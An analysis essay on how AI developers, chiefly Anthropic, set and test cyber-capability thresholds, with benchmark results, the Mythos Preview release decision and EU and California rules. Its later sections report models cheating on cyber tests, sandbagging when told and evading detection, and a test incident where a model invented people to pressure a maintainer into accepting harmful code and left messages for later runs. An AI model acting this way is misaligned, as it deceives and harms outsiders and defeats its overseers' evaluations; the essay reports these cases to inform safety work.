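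Neither the policy nor its change log gives a specific reason for the lack of a cyber threshold, but two passages suggest one. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures. Most cyber-attacks, including very expensive ones, arguably fall short of catastrophic risk in this sense. That is harder to argue for an attack that shuts down electricity or payments across a large country, and the old entry was already about sophisticated and destructive attacks.

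Anthropic has revised version 3 of its scaling policy four times without adding a cyber row to the table. In July's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the table covers the same four areas. The policy also ties the off-cycle analysis it requires for a significantly more capable public model to those areas, so Anthropic may include cyber in that analysis but doesn't have to.

The gap is wider for models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but only if the risks concern misalignment or automated research. A model that was exceptional only at hacking wouldn't trigger this requirement, even though thieves or a dishonest employee could do a lot of damage with it. The main text of version 3.0 had referred more broadly to internal models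 that posed "significant risks" beyond those of public ones.

Cyber ability can still affect Anthropic's conclusions under the policy in two indirect ways. One is through misalignment risk, because a model that is good at hacking has more opportunity to do harm on its own. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", after disclosing that its models had broken into real systems during cyber tests.

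The other is through automated research. Anthropic recommends that once AI can do the work of large research teams, developers should show that no user, including a powerful state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm with it. This would include harm from cyber-attacks. But Anthropic makes this recommendation for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow it alone. As of September 2026, it thought its models were still well below that level of research ability.

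### The cyber tiers in the compliance framework

Anthropic covers cyber in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. It published the framework on December 19, 2025, shortly before a California law required one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework covers cyber offense as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic evaluates models against these risks using a system of tiers. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* adds harmful manipulation to the list and confirms that cyber is in the compliance framework and absent from the RSP's thresholds.

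Cyber appeared in both documents for about ten weeks, so Anthropic still had a formal process for assessing cyber capability when it dropped cyber from the RSP in February. This makes the removal less alarming than it would seem from the RSP alone.

The two documents also define catastrophe very differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview quotes the compliance framework's definition, which includes more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. A computer worm or a large ransomware campaign could plausibly do that much financial damage without threatening the stability of the world. Cyber fits more naturally under the compliance framework's lower standard, which may be why Anthropic left it there.

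Anthropic's announcement doesn't define the cyber tiers or list the safeguards for each. A result from the harmful manipulation part of the framework gives some idea of how a tier works in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range associated with Tier 2. Anthropic classified the finding as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people as targets.

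Anthropic can attach a range of test scores to a tier, much like one of OpenAI's indicator thresholds, and then decide whether to believe a model's score. Discounting a score is sensible if the test is bad, but most of Anthropic's older cyber tests are also saturated. If it discounted high scores on those too, they could never establish that a model had reached a higher cyber tier. The rule in version 2.2 would have resolved the doubt in favor of more safeguards. In the summary of the September card, Anthropic doesn't explain whether an inconclusive result has the same effect under the compliance framework.

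Under the framework, Anthropic also gives external evaluators versions of a model with and without training against harmful behavior, and uses their findings when it assesses the risks and decides whether to launch. This testing is the closest Anthropic comes to a formal cyber assessment before release.

Anthropic describes the RSP, its voluntary policy, as its view of what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. For cyber, however, the document written for regulators goes further than the RSP, because it has predefined levels and the RSP has none.

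### Claude's scores up to Opus 4.6

Because Anthropic sets no cyber threshold, its cyber tests mainly show how each model compares with earlier ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used challenges in web security, cryptography, exploiting programs, reverse engineering and network attacks, plus Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic used the same categories for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

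| Model | Cybench | CyberGym | Firefox 147 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 65% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 67% | 15.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 83% | 84% |

The Cybench figures come from hugobowne, who summarized the charts in the Mythos Preview card. They are success rates for single attempts at 35 of the 40 challenges, corrected after Anthropic found that its grading software sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, a model gets a general description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to reproduce the flaw.

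Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model before Mythos Preview. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the model's system card, quotes Anthropic as writing that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". The critique objects that Anthropic still had no formal cyber threshold at any safety level and had not defined what ability would require its strictest safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same complaint in *Claude Opus 4.6*, writing that the model had saturated the cyber tests "but they say it's fine."

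The critics are right that this should have counted as a warning. Saturation means that the developer can't tell how dangerous the model is, or how much more dangerous the next one will be. It doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the tests may have been too easy.

Anthropic responded more systematically to a similar problem in AI research, where it did have thresholds. In February 2026, it explained that it was finding it harder to rule out that a model had reached the lower research threshold, and that its judgments had become more subjective than it wanted. For this reason, when it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The RSP required staff to defend a specific claim about research, but no equivalent claim about cyber. When staff found the research claim hard to defend, the company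 took on an extra obligation.

### Why did Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview?

Anthropic first suspected during training that Mythos Preview was unusual, when early signs pointed to very strong general abilities. It was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. The review was meant to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24, the same day that version 3.0 of the RSP took effect.

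The cyber results came from several kinds of test:

The model found zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers with very little human direction, and in many cases it turned them into working exploits. Anthropic considers tests on real software like these more informative than capture-the-flag challenges, and they were central to its decision.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and asked it to turn them into exploits. The test covered 50 categories of crash, with five attempts at each. Mythos Preview scored 84% and ran its own code in 181 of the 250 attempts (72.4%), according to hugobowne in *Overview*. Opus 4.6 scored 15.2%.

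Outside testers reported that an early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of their private cyber ranges (simulated networks for practicing attacks) from start to finish. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network that they thought would take an expert more than ten hours.

The Firefox result is a little less impressive than it looks, because the test used the browser's JavaScript engine without the outer defenses that a real attacker would also have to break through, and nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and that one unreliably.

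The outside testers also found that the model failed on a range that simulated industrial control systems and found no new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox. The ranges it completed had no active defenders. The testers concluded that it could carry out whole attacks by itself on at least small company networks with weak security. They considered their results a lower bound because the model was still making progress when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

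The testers may also have had a weaker model than Anthropic's partners did. Epoch AI distinguishes between an early internal version of Mythos Preview, about as good at cyber tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the much stronger version Anthropic gave to partners in April. If the testers had a version close to the early one, their results are weak evidence of how far the final model had advanced. A test during training can give useful early warning, but the developer needs to repeat it on the finished model.

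Anthropic announced on April 7 that it wouldn't make Mythos Preview generally available. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited group of organizations that maintain important software, on terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. It monitored their use for three categories of activity: clearly prohibited work such as building worms, high-risk work such as developing exploits, and common but potentially harmful work such as looking for vulnerabilities. It didn't automatically block any of these activities, because trusted defenders needed them.

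No threshold in the RSP required the restriction. Anthropic stated in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its assessment under the policy had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. For new chemical and biological weapons, it expected the risk to stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

Anthropic's account of the decision doesn't mention a cyber tier in the compliance framework either. The company wrote that it had "elected to restrict access" in response to the improvement in cyber ability. The published evidence suggests that its leadership judged a set of test results without a predefined trigger.

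### Would a cyber threshold have made a difference?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* called Anthropic's decision "responsible, yet ultimately voluntary". The group worried that little would reliably compel the next developer with a comparable model to show the same restraint.

A threshold in the RSP would only partly have answered this objection, because the RSP is also voluntary. Anthropic can amend it, and other companies don't have to follow it. But a threshold would have committed Anthropic in advance, and customers, competitors and critics can notice a broken commitment much more easily than an unusually lenient judgment.

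A threshold would not necessarily have led to a more cautious release, either. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, so under OpenAI's framework it would have been very difficult to rule out High, and Critical would have been a serious possibility. But OpenAI released Astra broadly two days after finding that it met the Critical threshold, while Anthropic, which had no threshold, chose a much narrower release for Mythos Preview. This was a single decision, though, and is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do under greater commercial pressure.

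The old Cyber Operations entry would have fitted the case well. It listed new zero-day exploit chains among the abilities of concern and phased release among the possible responses. But it required Anthropic only to consider a phased release, so even under version 2.2 the company could still have decided to release the model to everybody.

The strongest argument for a threshold is that it could have had a warning level below it. Anthropic wrote in April that it was still developing the safeguards it would need for future models on general release. It already had classifiers, automated filters that recognize risky requests, but it could have begun the remaining work earlier if saturation on Opus 4.6 had triggered a response plan. Withholding the model gave Anthropic the time that an early warning is supposed to provide, but it also kept the model from most defenders.

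A warning level based on the Firefox scores would have been hard to set. Opus 4.6 scored 15.2% and Mythos Preview 84%, so an alarm at 20%, 50% or 80% would not have gone off for any released model before Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have needed either an alarm low enough to include Opus 4.6 or regular tests of unfinished versions of Mythos Preview. The second approach seems better, since the early version that Epoch AI describes was much weaker than the final one and might have set off an alarm between the two scores. Anthropic created the test only after Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, so it could not have used the test any earlier.

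### From withholding a model to limiting its use

Anthropic has since resumed releasing its strongest models to the public, with restrictions on their use. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks many risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organizations it has vetted.

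Anthropic judged this model to have the strongest overall cyber abilities of any it had released. It matched or exceeded Mythos 5, the previous model in the series, across the company's internal cyber tests. It also did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the tests in the card, which included ExploitBench, the Firefox test, OSS-Fuzz and ExploitGym. Anthropic no longer includes Cybench and CyberGym among the capability tests it reports in the card.

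Because of these results, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1, meaning that its classifiers block some harmless or borderline requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This margin is different from the safety buffer that Google DeepMind leaves below its CCL. Fable 5.1's classifiers still cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's. Users at every level of access can ask Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, a routine task for defenders.

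This kind of margin can protect the public from the current model, and Anthropic can adjust it quickly, but it provides no advance warning of what the next model will be able to do. It also depends on the classifiers withstanding attempts to bypass them. Encouragingly, Anthropic had found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 by its release.

Anthropic can't limit its cyber tests to models it has trained for security work, because any large improvement in coding or reasoning may also improve hacking. Anthropic described Opus 5 as a general-purpose model with no specific training for cyber tasks, and attributed whatever cyber skill it had to general progress.

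In practice, Anthropic now compares each new model's cyber scores with those of its recent predecessors and adjusts the safeguards to match. This method could miss a series of modest improvements. Version 2 of the RSP avoided this problem by comparing each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment.

Mythos Preview could serve as a similar fixed point for cyber. By withholding it, Anthropic in effect identified a level of ability at which its existing safeguards weren't good enough for general release. Anthropic could write that level into the RSP, using tests on real software as well as scores, and set an alert below it for models with weaker safeguards. For models more capable than Mythos Preview, it would need a second level and harder tests, since a score of 84% on the Firefox test leaves little room to measure further progress.

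## Which results are good warning signals, and which are not?

A good warning signal for cyber capability changes before the dangerous capability arrives, rarely misses it, and still has room to rise. No type of test met all three criteria in 2026. Long attacks on simulated networks come closest, if testers count the steps a model completes and give it plenty of computing time. Exploits in real software are stronger evidence but usually come too late to serve as a warning, and knowledge questions now add very little.

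| Signal | Does it move early? | When might it wrongly stay silent? | Room to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Yes, often far too early | Rarely | Very little |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | Yes | Testers stop the model too soon, or the danger lies in a skill the set leaves out | Little on older sets |
| Cyber ranges, scored by steps | Yes | The budget is small, or the model gets stuck on one early step | Some, if testers add defenders |
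| Exploits in real software | Usually late | Testers try few targets or give up too soon | Plenty, as long as the targets are new |
| Human uplift studies | Only if they start early | There are too few participants | Plenty |
| Expert judgment | Sometimes | Experts lack evidence, or their employer wants to release the model | No fixed ceiling |

### Why an easy test is worth running

An easy test is useful mainly when a model fails it. A model that can't exploit a simple, well-known flaw almost certainly can't break into a hardened operating system, so testers can stop there. If the model passes, they learn only that they need a harder test.

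Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. Dangerous models nearly always pass an easy test, so 98 of the 100 pass. At first, 40% of the harmless models pass too. A few years later, harmless models have improved so much that 98% of them pass.

| | Models that fail | Share of these that are dangerous | Models that pass | Share of these that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of harmless models pass | 542 | 0.4% | 458 | 21% |
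| 98% of harmless models pass | 20 | 10% | 980 | 10% |

Before any testing, a given model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. In the first row, that chance falls to 0.4% if the model fails the test, which is a very good reason to stop testing. In the second row, either result leaves the chance at 10%. The test is saturated, so it always signals danger and can no longer rule it out.

This reasoning also depends on dangerous models passing the test. If a poor setup made 30 of them fail instead of 2, and nothing else changed, about 5% of the models that failed in the first row would be dangerous, 14 times the previous share. Nobody could detect the increase from the scores.

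Some quite demanding tests are already saturated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of self-contained hacking tasks, including six that it expects would take a human expert more than eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Both models were limited to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). AISI keeps this limit partly because, without it, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can handle.

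Handicapping the model can make an old test useful for tracking trends again. But a failure under a handicap no longer rules out a dangerous capability, because an attacker won't accept the same limit. The alternative is to keep adding harder tasks, but models soon solve those too. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. A developer therefore needs the next test ready while models are still failing the current one.

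### Quizzes and capture-the-flag challenges

Scores on knowledge questions rise first, but they rise long before a model can carry out an attack. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that advanced models know a great deal about hacking but can't solve tasks at the same level. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which presents a collection of more than 10,000 cybersecurity tests, reaches the same conclusion. In one part of the benchmark, AI agents attacked each other's machines while defending their own. Ties were the most common result, and the paper calls the lack of successful attacks its most striking observation. The models were from 2025 and at least some of the matches lasted just 20 minutes, so newer models with more time might do far better. Even so, the gap between knowledge and ability is a good reason not to base an alert threshold on knowledge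 questions.

Capture-the-flag challenges test real skills, but a model can also find a flag without hacking anything. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 public challenges. Two AI judges read the record of each attempt to establish where the flag first appeared and whether an attack had come before it. Security researchers checked a sample and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine.

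The models recovered 1,056 flags. Executed attacks supported 72.9% of these, and reasoning that human reviewers accepted supported another 10.9%. The remaining 16.2% had neither. On Cybench, which Anthropic and others have used to track their models, the unsupported share was 31%. In one Cybench attempt, the model couldn't reach its target, so it found the organizers' published solution online and copied the flag.

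Most of the unsupported flags came from badly built challenges that left the flag in plain view (151 cases), and only 17 came from memory or from looking up the answer. The second figure probably understates the effect of memory, because a model that remembers a published solution and carries it out would count as having executed an attack, although it might fail against a new target.

*CTFusion* (2026) tested agents in live competitions, whose challenges no model could have seen beforehand. Milner and colleagues report that the agents solved 6.3% of these challenges, compared with 14.4% of an older public set. The live challenges may have been harder, so memorization does not necessarily explain the whole gap.

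AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its cyber tests, such as by searching for solutions online or attacking a system that wasn't the target. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models was little help, since they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing a score, which is slow but seems unavoidable for now.

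All these errors raise scores, so they mostly cause false alarms. That is tolerable in a screening test, where a false alarm only leads to a harder test. Inflated scores are a bigger problem when a developer uses them to estimate how far a model is from a threshold. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by an attack, every model's score fell by 17% to 23% and the models' ranking changed.

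### Attacks on whole networks

Capture-the-flag sets have another weakness, which better scoring can't fix. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) argues that they reward mastery of particular techniques and can't show whether a model can plan a complete attack. Cyber ranges do test planning, and they can give an early signal if testers use a good scoring method.

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The rate of completed attacks gave no early warning of this result, because it was zero for every earlier model.

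The step counts rose much more gradually. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and Mythos Preview, released two months later, completed 22. An alert set at half the steps would have been triggered by Opus 4.6, before any model could carry out the whole attack. That level is easy to choose in hindsight, and some steps are much harder than others, but this is still the clearest example in the published results of a test where scores rose early enough to give useful warning.

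Step counts also show where a model failed. Mythos Preview at first couldn't complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial plant. It got stuck in the ordinary office network before it had a proper chance to attack the industrial equipment, so the failure was little evidence of how well it could do that. A later version of the same model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

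Models have now completed both ranges, and AISI thinks undefended ranges like these are too easy to show differences between the best models. It plans to make harder ones by adding monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. An undefended range is still a fair screen, because a model that can't take one over is unlikely to manage a defended network.

Very few studies have checked whether range scores predict success against real systems. One case from AISI suggests that the skills carry over. AISI let several models look for weaknesses in a cloud environment that its own staff used, and one of them found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. The attack needed five steps, and finding it cost less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A single success isn't enough to estimate how often models fail at such work, so developers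 can't use it to decide what range score should worry them.

### Exploits in real software

Results from tests on real software need less interpretation. The survey *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes ExploitGym, in which a model gets an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit. Its 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and the core of the Linux operating system. According to the survey, even these results aren't estimates of the risk of real attacks, because they don't measure who would use the ability or what defenders would do.

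Such tests are poor early warnings because a model that produces working exploits for unknown flaws in hardened systems already has much of the ability that OpenAI's Critical threshold describes. A success is excellent evidence for the final decision but leaves no time to prepare. Developers could get earlier notice by scoring the stages separately: finding a crash, explaining it, exploiting it with the software's defenses switched off, and exploiting it with them on. A model that reliably reached the third stage would be a clear warning that the fourth may be near.

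New software and new flaws appear all the time, so scores on this kind of test should have room to rise for longer than scores on the others. That doesn't apply to a test built on a fixed set of known flaws, because descriptions of those flaws end up in training data.

### Which skills should the alarm cover?

An alert threshold can work as intended and still be based on the wrong skill. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to find out which skills matter by starting from real attacks. They studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber-attacks, along with records of past break-ins, and picked seven common types of attack, such as phishing, malware and attacks on unknown flaws.

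They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that require the most time, money or expertise. They gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges that tested the skills needed at those stages. The model solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones.

| Skill | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Operational security, such as avoiding detection | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
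| Reconnaissance | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

A developer that tested only exploitation, as many did, would have seen almost no ability, even though the model succeeded in two out of five attempts at staying hidden. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the challenges in staying hidden may have been easier because they required fewer long, error-free sequences of commands. The percentages also rest on a small number of challenges. Even so, an average over the whole set would have hidden a large difference between skills, so it makes sense to give each bottleneck skill its own alarm.

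A model that succeeds at a bottleneck may still not help an attacker, and only a human uplift study can measure that help directly. Such studies are slow, and small ones can miss a real effect. Suppose that 20% of participants complete an attack without the model and 30% complete it with the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 290 people in each group. A trial with 30 in each would probably miss the difference, and a developer might be reassured by the result. Small trials are more useful for observing where people get stuck and whether the model gets them past it.

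How participants use the model also matters. The penetration-testing survey describes newcomers who got a useful overview and a clear plan from an AI assistant but then deferred to it instead of thinking for themselves. That is bad for learning, but it may not matter to an attacker if the model is good enough to rely on.

### What can experts add?

The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing threshold decisions on several kinds of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to be conclusive. It admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough, so every finding depends partly on expert judgment, whatever the scores.

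The forum lists five abilities that would strongly suggest a model had reached a threshold:

- planning attacks
- finding new zero-day exploits
- developing complex malware
- gaining higher privileges inside a system
- attacking a hardened target without human help

This list is sensible for the final decision but less useful for early warning, because a model that can do the last item is already dangerous. Experts help more at the earlier stage when they predict what the next model will do, since others can then check whether they were right.

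Forecasts have a mixed record so far. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that the latest models follow long-term trends, and cites researchers who forecast in early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. That forecast was largely accurate. In cyber, however, AISI sharply raised its estimate of the pace of progress in February 2026, and the next two models it reported on exceeded even the new estimate. Forecasts of general coding skill may therefore underestimate progress in hacking.

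### How a small budget silences an alarm

The most common reason for a misleadingly low score may be that testers stop the model too soon. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at that limit, so even these scores are lower bounds.

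AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and that no model finished "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the long attacks that a warning system is supposed to detect. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed 30 commands per challenge, while the security company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns when it studied the same question with AISI.

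The token budget used in a test can greatly affect whether an alarm triggers. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points, so this model would score about 17.5% with 10 million tokens. A test with that budget would not trigger an alarm set at 20%, although the model could score well above 20% with a larger budget.

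Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a developer that keeps its old token budget will underestimate each new model by more than the last. Lowering the alarm threshold by a fixed amount would not correct for this. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of task a frontier model can reliably complete from about 2 hours to 14. The past year's trend in task length is also about 60% steeper when measured with the larger budget.

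Cost is a poor excuse for this, at least for capture-the-flag tasks. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI around $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,550, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. Long cyber ranges and expert time cost more, but developers could at least publish their budgets and say whether scores were still rising when testing stopped.

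### Does it matter if a model knows it's in a test?

A model that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly on it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell apart 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

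Models were already good at recognizing tests in 2025. On an earlier benchmark that Li and colleagues built on, they scored up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, the category closest to cyber tests. A capture-the-flag challenge must be among the easiest tests to recognize, since the instructions tell the model to find a flag.

There is also evidence that this awareness changes behavior. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being in a test.

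Those experiments concern how a model behaves, not whether it hides a skill. None of these studies found a model concealing hacking ability on its own initiative. OpenAI's tests of Astra did show that a model can underperform when instructed to and usually avoid detection, so concealment is possible. So far, small budgets are a better-documented cause of low cyber scores than concealment, and they are easier to fix.

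AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. A few failures on tasks that an older model solved are therefore normal, and only a broad drop would be suspicious.

### Warnings from misuse and outside testers

Threat-intelligence teams, who track hackers and their methods, see what people actually do with a model. Rodriguez and colleagues drew partly on Google's records of Gemini use by known hacking groups, many of them linked to governments, from more than 20 countries. The groups used AI to research published flaws, gather information about organizations, improve phishing messages and fix malicious code. Much of this was routine work that capture-the-flag scores barely measure. Google's team concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and was not yet giving them breakthrough abilities.

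Misuse reports come late because attackers must already have the model. They also miss anyone who avoids detection or runs a downloaded model privately. They are useful as warnings about the next model. If attackers already rely on the current model for a stage of their work that takes a lot of time or money, a higher score by the next model at that stage is more concerning than the same improvement elsewhere.

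Outside testers can warn of dangerous capabilities before a model is released. AISI keeps its tasks private, so models are less likely to have seen the answers, and it has no product to launch. But a reassuring result can become outdated when a new version of the model keeps the same name, as happened with Mythos Preview.

### When models attacked real systems during tests

Several warnings in 2026 came from accidents. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that testers had run seven models on two cyber ranges 122 times, with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of those runs, the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

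In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. The model also left messages that later runs found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said it had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

The score for such a run shows only whether the model solved the range, not that it deceived a stranger or that separate runs began to cooperate. AISI had not seen a model target real people like this before. Its ordinary security monitoring detected this behavior, since nobody had built monitoring for the test itself.

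The incident is weaker evidence of how often models would do this elsewhere. Faulty instructions in some runs made the task appear unsolvable within the rules, and nobody had told the model to leave outsiders alone. Many of the actions were also part of one connected effort, so they are not 19 independent warnings.

Other developers had accidents similar to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google confirmed that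 their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

In these cases, Anthropic's models did harm partly because they wrongly believed they were in a test. This complicates the usual worry about test awareness, which had been that a model would recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

The break-ins also showed that models could get into real systems that nobody had set up as exercises, which a score on a simulated range cannot show. They are much less useful for judging how close a model is to a capability threshold, because the victims' defenses may have been weak. After a break-in, a developer should immediately tighten its test environment and reassess the model, even if every cyber score is still below the alarm level.

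## Who checks that a warning leads to action, and what does the law require?

When a cyber test triggers an alert, the company's own staff decide what it means. Two laws now limit their discretion. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Both call for large developers to write down thresholds and act on them. Neither specifies a cyber test score or the size of the safety buffer, so each company still designs most of the warning system that regulators hold it to.

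### What the EU asks for

Developers can show they comply with the AI Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may comply in other ways. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

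A developer that follows the Code must divide cyber risk into measurable tiers based on what models can do, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. The developer may use a different standard for some other risks, but tiers are compulsory for four, including cyber offence. That would explain why Anthropic has cyber tiers in its compliance framework and none in its scaling policy.

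The developer also has to run lighter tests, which can be fully automated, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies throughout a model's life. The Code suggests basing these points on time, training compute, stage of development, who can use the model, or the tools and computing power the model has. If the results are worrying, the developer tests more widely or does a full assessment. It must do a full assessment before release in any case, and must normally update its report on its most capable models every six months. The companies have mostly dropped regular intervals like this from their own frameworks.

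The Code requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. To set it, the developer has to consider how much the model might improve after the test, whether testers failed to bring out its full ability, and whether attackers could get around the safeguards. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the developer has to state its assumptions. These forecasts could be very useful because a regulator can later compare them with what happened, and a company whose models keep reaching new tiers earlier than forecast needs a wider margin.

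The rule closest to an early warning applies when risks are still acceptable but a developer can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be. The developer must then take measures to keep them acceptable before it continues developing, releasing or using the model. This is stronger on paper than Google's own framework, in which an alert alone can't block a release, but its effect in practice depends heavily on what a company admits it can foresee.

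### What California asks for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves more decisions to the developer. A company with over $500 million in annual revenue has to publish a safety framework for its frontier models and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it applies as a result. Multiple tiers of thresholds are optional, and the law doesn't require a safety margin, a forecast, or testing between releases.

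Two definitions limit the law's coverage of cyber risk. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with fewer isn't covered, however good it is at hacking. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyber-attack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

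Google's cyber CCL covers the help a model gives people, and a criminal who directs a model at every step is presumably overseeing it. If Google ignored an alert about such help, it could argue that the alert did not concern catastrophic risk as California defines it. It is unclear whether a court would agree, since Google would still have broken a promise in its published framework.

### What would a complete set of rules look like?

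METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), updated that November, shows how a developer could fill in the gaps. It is written as if by an imaginary company that wants to meet both the EU and California rules. METR stresses that the example isn't a recommendation and may not reduce risk to an acceptable level.

The imaginary company starts assessing a model when pretraining begins. It runs lighter tests:

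- at each doubling of effective compute
- after each phase of post-training
- before giving more teams access to the model
- before giving the model new tools
- before using it for significant internal operations
- when it shows new abilities on benchmarks

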